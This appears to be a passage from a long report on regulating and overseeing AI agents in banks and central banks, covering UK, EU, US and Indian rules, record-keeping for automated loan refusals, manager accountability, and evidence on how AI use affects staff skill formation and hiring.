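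In late November, the FCA published a page of expectations specifically about agents for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. It reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies could themselves come under financial regulation if their agents arrange borrowing, make payments or take investment decisions for consumers. A company that sells Maria an agent to find and take out loans would be more likely to come under regulation than one that sells her bank a language model.

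The FCA also says that firms must include significant AI failures and near-misses in their incident reports, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). A bill before Parliament would move much of the detail of the senior managers' rules from statute to regulators' rulebooks, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

The EU's AI Act, which applies directly in every member state, classes AI that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, apart from systems for detecting fraud. The high-risk rules would therefore cover Maria's application but not one from a company. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop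 it. Article 26 requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight, but it doesn't say that a person must approve every loan refusal. A bank could argue that sampling, alerts and a stop switch are effective oversight of a lending agent, but nobody yet knows whether courts would agree. The duties for uses such as credit scoring were delayed and now start on 2 December 2027. The Act puts the design duties on the "provider", which need not be the company that trained the language model. A bank that builds its own credit agent on a general-purpose model and uses it under its own name has the duties of both provider and user.

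Three US banking regulators have replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from a wrong or misused model. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers. According to KPMG (2026), supervisors will criticise a bank only if weak risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of law.

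The guidance therefore covers only part of the process that led to Maria's refusal. It covers the credit-scoring model, which uses statistical methods to turn data into an estimate. It doesn't cover the agent that decided which debts to feed into the model, which is where the error happened. US banks still face limits on how they use excluded tools. A footnote in the guidance, quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, says a bank's own risk management should guide its controls for these tools. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which is binding, also entitles applicants to the specific reasons for a refusal, whether a person or an agent made the decision. The regulators said they would ask for information on banks' use of AI agents, which may lead to guidance later.

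The RBI took the opposite course and included AI in general guidance on models. In its draft, it tells banks to consider a model's autonomy when they rate its risk, and not to let a low score on one factor cancel out a high score on another, so a very simple agent that refuses thousands of loans would still rate as risky. Under the draft, customers dealing with an AI system must be able to switch to a person on request. Comments closed on 24 July 2026. The final version would still be guidance, though banks tend to take a supervisor's guidance seriously.

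### Proving how a refusal came about

Six months later, Maria complains to an ombudsman, who asks the bank why it refused her. By then the supplier has updated the model twice. The entry in the bank's log is "refused: existing debts too high".

Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, calls the bank's problem a verifiability gap:

gap = max(0, evidence required − evidence available)

A bank needs more evidence as it gives a system more authority. If an agent only summarises Maria's file, the bank needs little, because a loan officer can explain the decision. If the agent refuses her application, the bank needs enough evidence for someone to establish afterwards how the agent reached that decision. This applies even when the refusal was right, because a bank may be unable to explain a particular decision made by a fair and accurate agent.

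Han also uses information theory to calculate the minimum information a record must contain. If a refusal could have come about in eight equally likely ways, the record needs at least log₂ 8, or 3, bits of information to identify which one occurred, and the word "refused" provides none. A larger log isn't necessarily better, because a million lines of timestamps may not show which debts the agent counted. Han acknowledges that a record can meet the minimum without being useful.

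The log of Maria's case records the reason for the refusal but not where that reason came from. If one agent summarised her documents and another made the decision, the first may have left out the closing letter, and the second agent's explanation would still be consistent with the summary it received. The bank therefore has to keep a record of what the agents sent each other. The written reason may also not match what the model did, so an investigator would want to run the agent again without the car loan and see whether it still refuses.

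That test requires the version of the model that made the decision. Han illustrates this with a simple credit-scoring model, trained on real applications and then retrained on more data. The two versions were almost equally accurate overall but gave different decisions on 23 of 1,937 applications. The old version gave one applicant a risk score of 0.5580, just above the 0.55 threshold for refusal. The new version gave 0.5488, which sent the case to a person. A bank that kept only the new version could not reproduce the refusal. With the old version, Han could change one factor at a time and confirm that the stated reasons had produced the result.

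That model was not an agent, and it would be easy to preserve because it had only five inputs and always gave the same answer to the same application. A bank that recorded the score and the threshold could show, without rerunning the model, why it refused an application. Language models are harder to preserve because they often run on a supplier's computers. Han gave 32 invented financial cases to four successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, released over 185 days. The second version's usual verdicts were the same as the first's. In each of the last two versions, about one in ten differed from the first's, but not in the same cases. Every change was towards caution, such as from "buy" to "hold".

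Suppliers can also withdraw the settings that a rerun depends on. The newest of these models rejects any request that sets the randomness of its answers to zero. Fixing every available setting doesn't guarantee the same answer either. One hosted model, with its version and randomness fixed, gave a different verdict in 1 of 320 runs, while a small model on a local machine was consistent in all 320. One differing run is too few to estimate a rate, as Han says, but it shows that a bank can't promise an exact repeat.

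Consistency can also be misleading. With its randomness set to zero, the small local model gave the same answers every time it assessed the same 32 real loan applications, but it approved all of them, including 12 that the older scoring model had refused. An auditor who checked only whether the system repeated its decisions would have found no problem.

Han recommends that banks keep the exact data that each tool returned, the settings, the messages between agents, the policy thresholds in force and, where possible, the model itself. The bank should also reauthorise the agent whenever the model or the arrangement of agents changes materially. Under the RBI's draft, a material change similarly restarts validation and approval, and banks must keep documentation on retired models for at least ten years. But nobody can run a model from its documentation alone, and a supplier may have deleted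 the original long before the ten years are up.

Most complaints probably do not require an exact rerun of the agent's decision. Banks have defended human decisions for centuries with files and testimony, even though those decisions cannot be rerun. But an ombudsman can question a loan officer about the file, whereas if the agent has been updated since the decision, a different model will answer.

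A bank can reduce the problem by using the language model only to extract figures from Maria's documents and ordinary code to apply the debt limit. The code will give the same result in ten years. The record has to show which debts the model found and on which page, so that a person can compare them with the scan. In Maria's case the comparison would take a few minutes, and nobody would have to reconstruct the model's reasoning.

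### Central banks answer to the public

Most of these rules apply to supervised firms and generally do not bind the central bank. The RBI's draft covers institutions from commercial banks to credit information companies, but not the RBI itself. The UK's regime for senior managers does not cover the Bank of England either, although the Bank has chosen to apply the regime's core principles to its own senior staff. General laws can still apply to central banks. For example, the EU AI Act covers public authorities that use high-risk systems, but its list of high-risk uses does not include checking bond trades or forecasting inflation.

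A central bank answers mainly to parliament, the courts and the public. If its agent wrongly verifies a $50 million bond purchase, there may be no outside supervisor to ask for the agent's log. Internal and national auditors may ask for it, and a parliamentary committee may do so much later if the loss becomes public. All of them are likely to expect at least as much evidence as a supervisor would. The institution could fill this gap by holding itself to the rules it sets for others. Mills says the FCA's own use of AI remains subject to the expectations it places on firms, including explainability and human oversight, and that human supervisors should keep deciding whether to intervene.

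Courts can demand reasons as well. In May 2020, Germany's Constitutional Court objected that the European Central Bank had not shown how it weighed the side effects of its bond purchases against their aims. The ECB eventually let the German authorities see internal documents on its deliberations. A central bank whose reasons existed only in an outdated model would have found it much harder to explain its decision.

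The limit central bankers usually set on AI is that it shouldn't make monetary policy decisions. Cecilia Skingsley, head of the BIS Innovation Hub, argued for keeping these decisions with people in 2024, as did Elvira Nabiullina, governor of Russia's central bank, in April 2026. The case for this holds even if AI forecasts better than people, which it may come to do if it doesn't already.

Setting an interest rate involves a choice between harms. Suppose inflation is 4% and unemployment is rising. A higher rate would bring inflation down sooner but put some people out of work. No later data can show that a committee struck the right balance, because that depends on how much weight one gives each harm. Parliaments delegate this choice to named people, whom they can question and eventually replace. When UK inflation is more than one percentage point away from its 2% target, the governor of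 the Bank of England has to write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why and what the Bank will do, and saying that a model recommended the decision would explain little.

A central bank's explanations also affect the economy. If people believe that the bank will bring inflation down, workers tend to ask for smaller pay rises and firms tend to raise prices less, which makes inflation easier to reduce. People may find a committee that can defend its reasons in public more credible than an AI system whose reasons change with the next update. This is a guess, and attitudes could change as people get used to AI.

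Reserving the final vote for people is a weaker safeguard than it seems if AI prepares everything they see. A committee that receives a single forecast from an agent, with no account of the alternatives, may have little real choice, but its members must still answer for the decision. They would be in a better position if staff could explain what drives the forecast and show how it changes under different assumptions.

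### Whether a named person only takes the blame

Suppose Maria's bank names Helen, its head of retail lending, as the senior manager responsible for the agent. The technology department chose the model, the supplier updates it every few months, and Helen gets one page of figures each quarter. If the agent wrongly refuses 3,000 people, the regulator will call Helen. The bank can blame her, while the people who could have prevented the refusals carry on as before. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in Helen's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

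Mills accepts part of this objection. As AI gains autonomy, people may be less able to exercise "meaningful human control" over the outcomes of its decisions. The reasonable-steps test gives Helen some protection, since the regulator can't punish her for failing to do the impossible. But if she could have done nothing to prevent the 3,000 refusals, and nobody else was responsible, then no individual is accountable for them. An employee who approves an agent's decisions has less protection, because their employer can discipline them without a regulator having to prove anything.

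Mills argues in favour of naming someone because personal accountability could stop firms from pursuing growth regardless of the consequences and treating fines as a price worth paying. Suppose launching the agent now would earn the bank €10 million and carries a 10% chance of a €30 million fine. The expected fine is €3 million, so the bank comes out €7 million ahead on average. Helen, however, would face a 10% chance of losing her career and receive very little of the €10 million, so she has good reason to insist on weekly samples, advance notice of model updates and a tested stop switch before the launch.

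This works only if the bank gives Helen what she asks for. If it doesn't, she can refuse the role or collect emails proving that she asked. The emails may protect Helen, but not Maria. Personal liability can also make managers so cautious that they block an agent that would have made fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced. People who responded to Mills's review said that clearer guidance on reasonable steps could give managers more confidence to use autonomous AI.

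The objection therefore applies to only some appointments, and a bank can check which kind it has made. Helen has real control if she can suspend the agent without asking anyone, delay a model update, pay for a re-check of refusals and see the raw results. A drill would show whether the agent stops when she says so. If the bank can't give her these powers, it should give the agent less authority. The agent could keep reading documents and approving clear cases, while a loan officer with time to read the last page decides whether to refuse people like Maria.

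## Training, hiring and keeping expertise

Even with time to read the last page of Maria's file, a loan officer has to recognise a closing letter and know that it cancels a debt. Officers usually learn this by working through hundreds of files, which the agent now does. An institution therefore has to teach its staff about AI and make sure they keep learning the work AI has taken over.

### What the Bulletin would teach

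In the copilot scenario, people still do the task, so they train to do it with a new tool. Bell and colleagues expect economists, lawyers, statisticians and support staff to learn to use AI in their existing work, interpret its output, and help technical colleagues adapt it to the bank's needs. They expect this training to be continuous because the tools change so fast. In the agent scenario, training focuses more on advanced technical skills, system management and supervision of the tools.

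In the deal check, a clerk with a copilot has to know which documents to give it and which fields it tends to misread. A clerk who oversees the agent needs to know just as much about bond confirmations, and also has to write the matching rules, read a log of tool calls, re-check a sample and suspend the agent when something looks wrong.

Both scenarios require new roles, and the agent scenario probably requires more. Bell and colleagues list machine-learning researchers, operations engineers who keep models running, data engineers, AI ethics officers and AI trainers. Data engineers might spend more time making data clean and consistent before it reaches an agent, because no user is there to notice a bad figure.

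Existing jobs change too. Routine work becomes less important, much as personal computers reduced the need for typists. AI specialists have to learn what a central bank does and which rules it must follow, and other staff have to learn what the agents can and can't do.

This is sensible advice, but it treats supervision mainly as a technical skill. A clerk who can read logs perfectly could still miss that a confirmation belongs to a different purchase.

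### Why central banks struggle to hire

Central banks find it hard to recruit people for the new roles. Bell and colleagues report that when the Central Bank Governance Network surveyed 52 of its members in May 2024, almost 90% said recruitment had become harder over the previous five years, and 83% said workforce planning had become more complex. Cyber security, IT, fintech, data science and AI were among the hardest areas to recruit for.

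Public institutions often can't match private salaries for these skills, and many also face legal limits on hiring. In the survey, 58% of central banks faced legal or regulatory limits on recruitment. 47% had rules about where they could find candidates, such as hiring only through civil service exams, and 43% had citizenship requirements.

These figures are more than two years old, and they compare 2024 with 2019, so much of the period came before ChatGPT. They are better evidence of a general shortage of technical staff than of anything specific to agents. The shortage has probably not eased. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (Sisodia, 2026), a review of research on AI and junior finance jobs, cites Eisfeldt and Schubert's finding that demand for AI skills in finance and insurance job advertisements roughly tripled between ChatGPT's release and mid-2024.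 In an October 2025 report to the G20, the BIS still listed investment in human capital among the challenges of using generative AI, and suggested that central banks share their experience so that each needs fewer specialists.

Bell and colleagues see contractors and consultants as a way to fill short-term gaps, but warn of risks to continuity and information security. Continuity matters a good deal with agents. If the contractor who wrote the deal agent's matching rules leaves, the remaining staff may not know why the rules ignore a difference in the fifth decimal place.

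Many central banks in the survey also worried about whether experienced staff could learn new skills and ways of working. But these staff have the knowledge that review depends on. Teaching a settlement clerk to read an agent's log is probably quicker than teaching an engineer what the clerk has learned from twenty years of failed settlements.

### How juniors become reviewers

Sisodia describes an "AI apprenticeship paradox", in which the workers who gain most from AI are often those who used to learn by doing the tasks it automates. A junior analyst using an AI agent can produce a decent credit assessment in her first month. But she has not had to find unexplained loans in the accounts herself, so she may not know where to look when the agent misses one.

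An analyst who relies on an AI agent can fail to develop expertise without being lazy. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) points out that when advice is usually right, following it is rational in every decision, but doing so removes the practice through which expertise forms. Suppose the agent is right 99% of the time and the analyst, working alone, is right 90% of the time. Accepting the agent's answers gives the bank better work today, but the analyst gets little practice at improving on 90%, and in five years the bank may promote her to check the agent.

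Reviewing an AI agent's output is a slow way to catch up on missing experience. If the agent makes one error in 1,000 cases and a reviewer checks 50 cases a day, she will see an error about once every 20 working days, and she won't learn from it if she misses it.

### Experiments on learning with AI

The experiment closest to on-the-job training comes from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made code none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant for help. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored about four points lower on average, a gap that Shen and Tamkin put at 17%, and did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

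The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining faults in code), the tested skill closest to reviewing an agent's work. The group without AI met more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how its members learned.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who asked only for explanations of concepts averaged 65%, while those who had it write all the code averaged 39%. Programmers who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it also did well. However, each group had only two to seven members. They also chose their own approach, so more curious people may simply have asked better questions.

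*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments, with 1,222 people in total. In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then on three more without help. The AI group solved 57% of the last three, and the other group solved 74%.

That gap is probably an overestimate. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could pass that test by copying answers. The exclusions removed 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the AI group, so the AI group kept more people who were bad at fractions. In a second experiment, they tested everyone before the AI was available and based the exclusions on that test. The gap shrank to six percentage points, 71% against 77%, but remained statistically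 significant.

They also asked people in the second experiment how they had used the AI:

| Use of AI during practice | Share of the AI group | Final problems solved without AI | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Had access but did not use it | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Comparison group without access | – | 77% | 7% |

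The third row shows that people who had the AI but never used it did better than people who never had it. The AI can hardly have caused that. The non-users were presumably more able or more determined, even though the groups' scores on the first test did not differ significantly. Differences between people may likewise explain some of the poor result for those who took direct answers. Liu and colleagues say that this comparison does not establish a cause.

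Good work with AI can also hide poor learning. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students with AI scored an average of 89% on a programming assessment, and 26 without it averaged 69%. Yet straight afterwards, only 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of code they had submitted, compared with 85% of the others. Similarly, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's speed on logic puzzles while using AI overstated how well they did later without it. A bank that judges trainees by their AI-assisted work could therefore overestimate how much they have learned.

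Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews several experiments with conflicting results on whether using AI harms learning. Barcaui gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a topic, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. But Contractor and Reyes, in an experiment with 211 people, found that access to an AI assistant raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations when people later worked without AI, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later, and it was largest among people who had asked for explanations.

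Fan concludes that the outcome seems to depend on who does the thinking, but that nobody has yet shown that this is the cause. The review also finds no basis for claiming either that AI is eroding skills across the population or that it isn't.

### Whether experienced people lose skill

The people in all these experiments were learning something or doing short exercises. A bank also needs to know whether an experienced reviewer gets worse after relying on AI, and the best evidence on that comes from medicine.

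Doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland, which looked only at examinations done without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

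The study had no comparison group, so the fall in detection may not mean that the doctors lost skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, although a loss of skill would be expected to reduce it.

A Norwegian trial then found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least five millimetres:

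| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group from the first phase to the last, which suggests that the doctors neither learned from the AI nor lost skill. But the trial was small, and its results for experienced doctors are still compatible with a fall from 28% to roughly 23%. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, but it compared only six doctors.

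### How far this applies to finance

None of these experiments tested bank staff. Most lasted between a few minutes and a few weeks, while a credit officer may wait three years to learn that a loan was a mistake. The people solving fractions received the same pay regardless of how well they did, whereas an analyst who wants a promotion has a reason to learn. These differences suggest the effects could be smaller in a bank.

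The effects may also be larger with agents than they were for the doctors in Norway, who used AI as a copilot and still performed every examination themselves. A settlement clerk whose agent compares 200 deals a day no longer compares any. Shen and Tamkin similarly expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because people no longer have to think about what to ask.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that novices learn less when they take answers from AI, but only weak evidence that experienced people lose what they already know. For a bank, this makes new recruits a more pressing concern than current reviewers. The reviewers learned the work before agents existed, but recruits will have to replace them when they retire.

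### Remedies, and which of them anyone has tested

The best-tested remedy is a tool that gives hints. Fan describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Compared with students who had no AI, those who practised maths with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse in a later exam without it. Students who used a version that gave hints did 127% better in practice and not detectably worse in the exam. A bank could similarly require first-year analysts to enter their view of a borrower before the copilot shows its assessment. They would work more slowly, and some would probably open another chatbot to get the answer.

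AI can also mark a person's work instead of doing it. In an experiment with 968 people, also included in Fan's review, Kumar and colleagues had people practise empathic communication while an AI system assessed and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. Reading a balance sheet is a different skill, but an institution could easily copy the arrangement by having an analyst write the assessment and the model list what she missed.

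Practice without AI is the most obvious remedy. Sisodia proposes a sequence of five steps for finance students:

1. Do the task without AI.
2. Do it again with AI.
3. Find planted errors in a piece of AI output.
4. Explain and defend the reasoning without help.
5. Some time later, apply it to a company they haven't seen before.

Sisodia does not claim that this works better than other training, and nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence. The last step is valuable because it measures what the student can still do alone.

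Such practice takes a noticeable amount of staff time. Suppose six junior analysts each do four loan files a week without the agent, taking two hours per file instead of half an hour. That uses an extra 36 hours a week, about one full-time job. A manager under pressure to show savings from AI will be tempted to cancel the practice, especially as nobody will notice the difference for several years.

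Banks could give reviewers better practice by planting errors in the work they check. An analyst who encounters one real error a month could encounter a planted one every day. She would learn from these if the bank told her soon afterwards what she had missed. The bank could also use the results to measure how well its reviewers catch errors.

Rotation could preserve skills if reviewers regularly returned to manual work, for example for one month in six. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating tasks to reduce fatigue, but none of the experiments above tested whether rotation preserves expertise. Another option, also untested in those experiments, is to pair junior and senior reviewers. The junior would write down a verdict first, and the senior would then explain where they disagree. Banks have always trained people in a similar way, so this is reasonable to try. But it takes up senior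 reviewers' time, and it will work less well if the next generation of seniors has never done the job without an agent.

### What banks plan for their staff

Banks' announcements range from large job cuts to promises of retraining. The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs* reported the plans of HSBC, Standard Chartered and Nordea in May 2026. The same newspaper's *The rise of the ‘digital colleague’?* covers two Singaporean banks. ING's training figure comes from Computer Weekly.

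| Bank | What it has said | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| HSBC | About 20,000 jobs could go, mainly in middle and back offices | Under review |
| Standard Chartered | More than 15% of corporate function roles will go by 2030 | Announced plan |
| Nordea | Up to 1,500 jobs will go | Announced plan, subject to union negotiations |
| DBS | It will protect "workers, not jobs" | Principle |
| OCBC | Roles will "naturally evolve and change" | Expectation |
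| ING | It has trained 5,000 employees in data and generative AI | Done |

ING wants the employees it trains to be able to challenge AI systems as well as use them, which is the right aim for people who review an agent's work. The number of employees trained doesn't measure whether they now catch more errors, but a test with planted errors before and after the course would.

DBS's principle is harder to assess. Its chief executive, Tan Su Shan, says AI will remove some parts of jobs and let employees do higher-value work. A bank can keep this promise to all its employees and still shrink by not replacing those who leave. This is much kinder than dismissing people, but it can also mean hiring very few juniors, which leaves the bank with few people to train as future reviewers.

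The cuts at HSBC would fall largely on middle and back offices, where staff check trades, settle payments and look for breaches of the rules. Agents can take over some of this work, and some of the staff are the best candidates to oversee them. HSBC's chief executive, Georges Elhedery, expects generative AI to "destroy" certain jobs and create others. Whether people whose jobs disappear can move into the new ones depends partly on how much the bank spends on retraining them.

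It is unclear how many of these job cuts AI will cause. The union for Danish finance workers sees no correlation between Nordea's plan and what AI can do. Sebastien de Brouwer of the European Banking Federation thinks labour shortages, an ageing population and strong unions may lead European banks to retrain staff instead. *The Capability Transfer* reports that AI was the leading reason US employers gave for announced job cuts for five months in a row up to July 2026, and that they had attributed 116,175 cuts to it so far that year. Yet total announced cuts were 41% lower than in 2025, and announced hiring was 37% higher. Some employers may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

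The signs are more worrying for young workers. Sisodia cites a study of US payroll data by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19%. The figures cover the whole economy, so the fall in finance could be larger or smaller.

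### Cutting jobs while keeping competent reviewers

A bank can cut jobs and still have competent reviewers if it recruits enough people to replace those who leave. In a steady state, the number it has to hire each year is

reviewers needed × share who leave each year ÷ share of recruits who become competent reviewers

If a bank needs 40 experienced reviewers, loses a tenth of them each year, and half of its recruits stay and become competent, it has to hire eight people a year (40 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5).

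If agents halve the number of reviewers the bank needs, it can hire four recruits a year. But if recruits learn so little from working with agents that only a quarter of them become competent, it has to go back to hiring eight. Agents can reduce the number of reviewers a bank needs and also make each one more expensive to train. A bank that counts only the first effect will hire too few recruits.

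The bank may not notice the effect of hiring less for years. Suppose it still needs 40 reviewers but cuts its intake from eight recruits a year to two, and training takes four years. For the first four years it still has 40 reviewers, because people hired before the cut are finishing their training, so the cut seems to save money without reducing the number of reviewers. After that, it gains one reviewer a year and continues to lose a tenth of its reviewers annually. It has about 34 after six years, 30 after eight and 26 after ten.

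Given how fast agents have improved, it is quite possible that 26 reviewers will be enough by then, and a bank that kept training 40 would have wasted money. But a shortage of reviewers is harder to fix than a surplus, because training more takes four years, whereas a bank with too many can stop hiring.

A bank that cuts its junior intake could hire experienced reviewers from competitors instead of training its own. But if most large banks do this in the same few years, there will be fewer reviewers to hire. Central banks would struggle more than most, since many can't match private salaries and some can't hire foreigners.

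A bank can reduce the risk of losing expertise by testing its trainees every year on cases without AI, and cutting its intake only while enough of them pass. It can also start by automating tasks that teach little about the work, such as copying figures between systems. Retraining is most useful for people whose tasks an AI agent takes over, such as settlement clerks, because they already know what a wrong deal looks like. A bank that plans both retraining and cuts should therefore choose its future reviewers from these clerks before deciding how many to dismiss.
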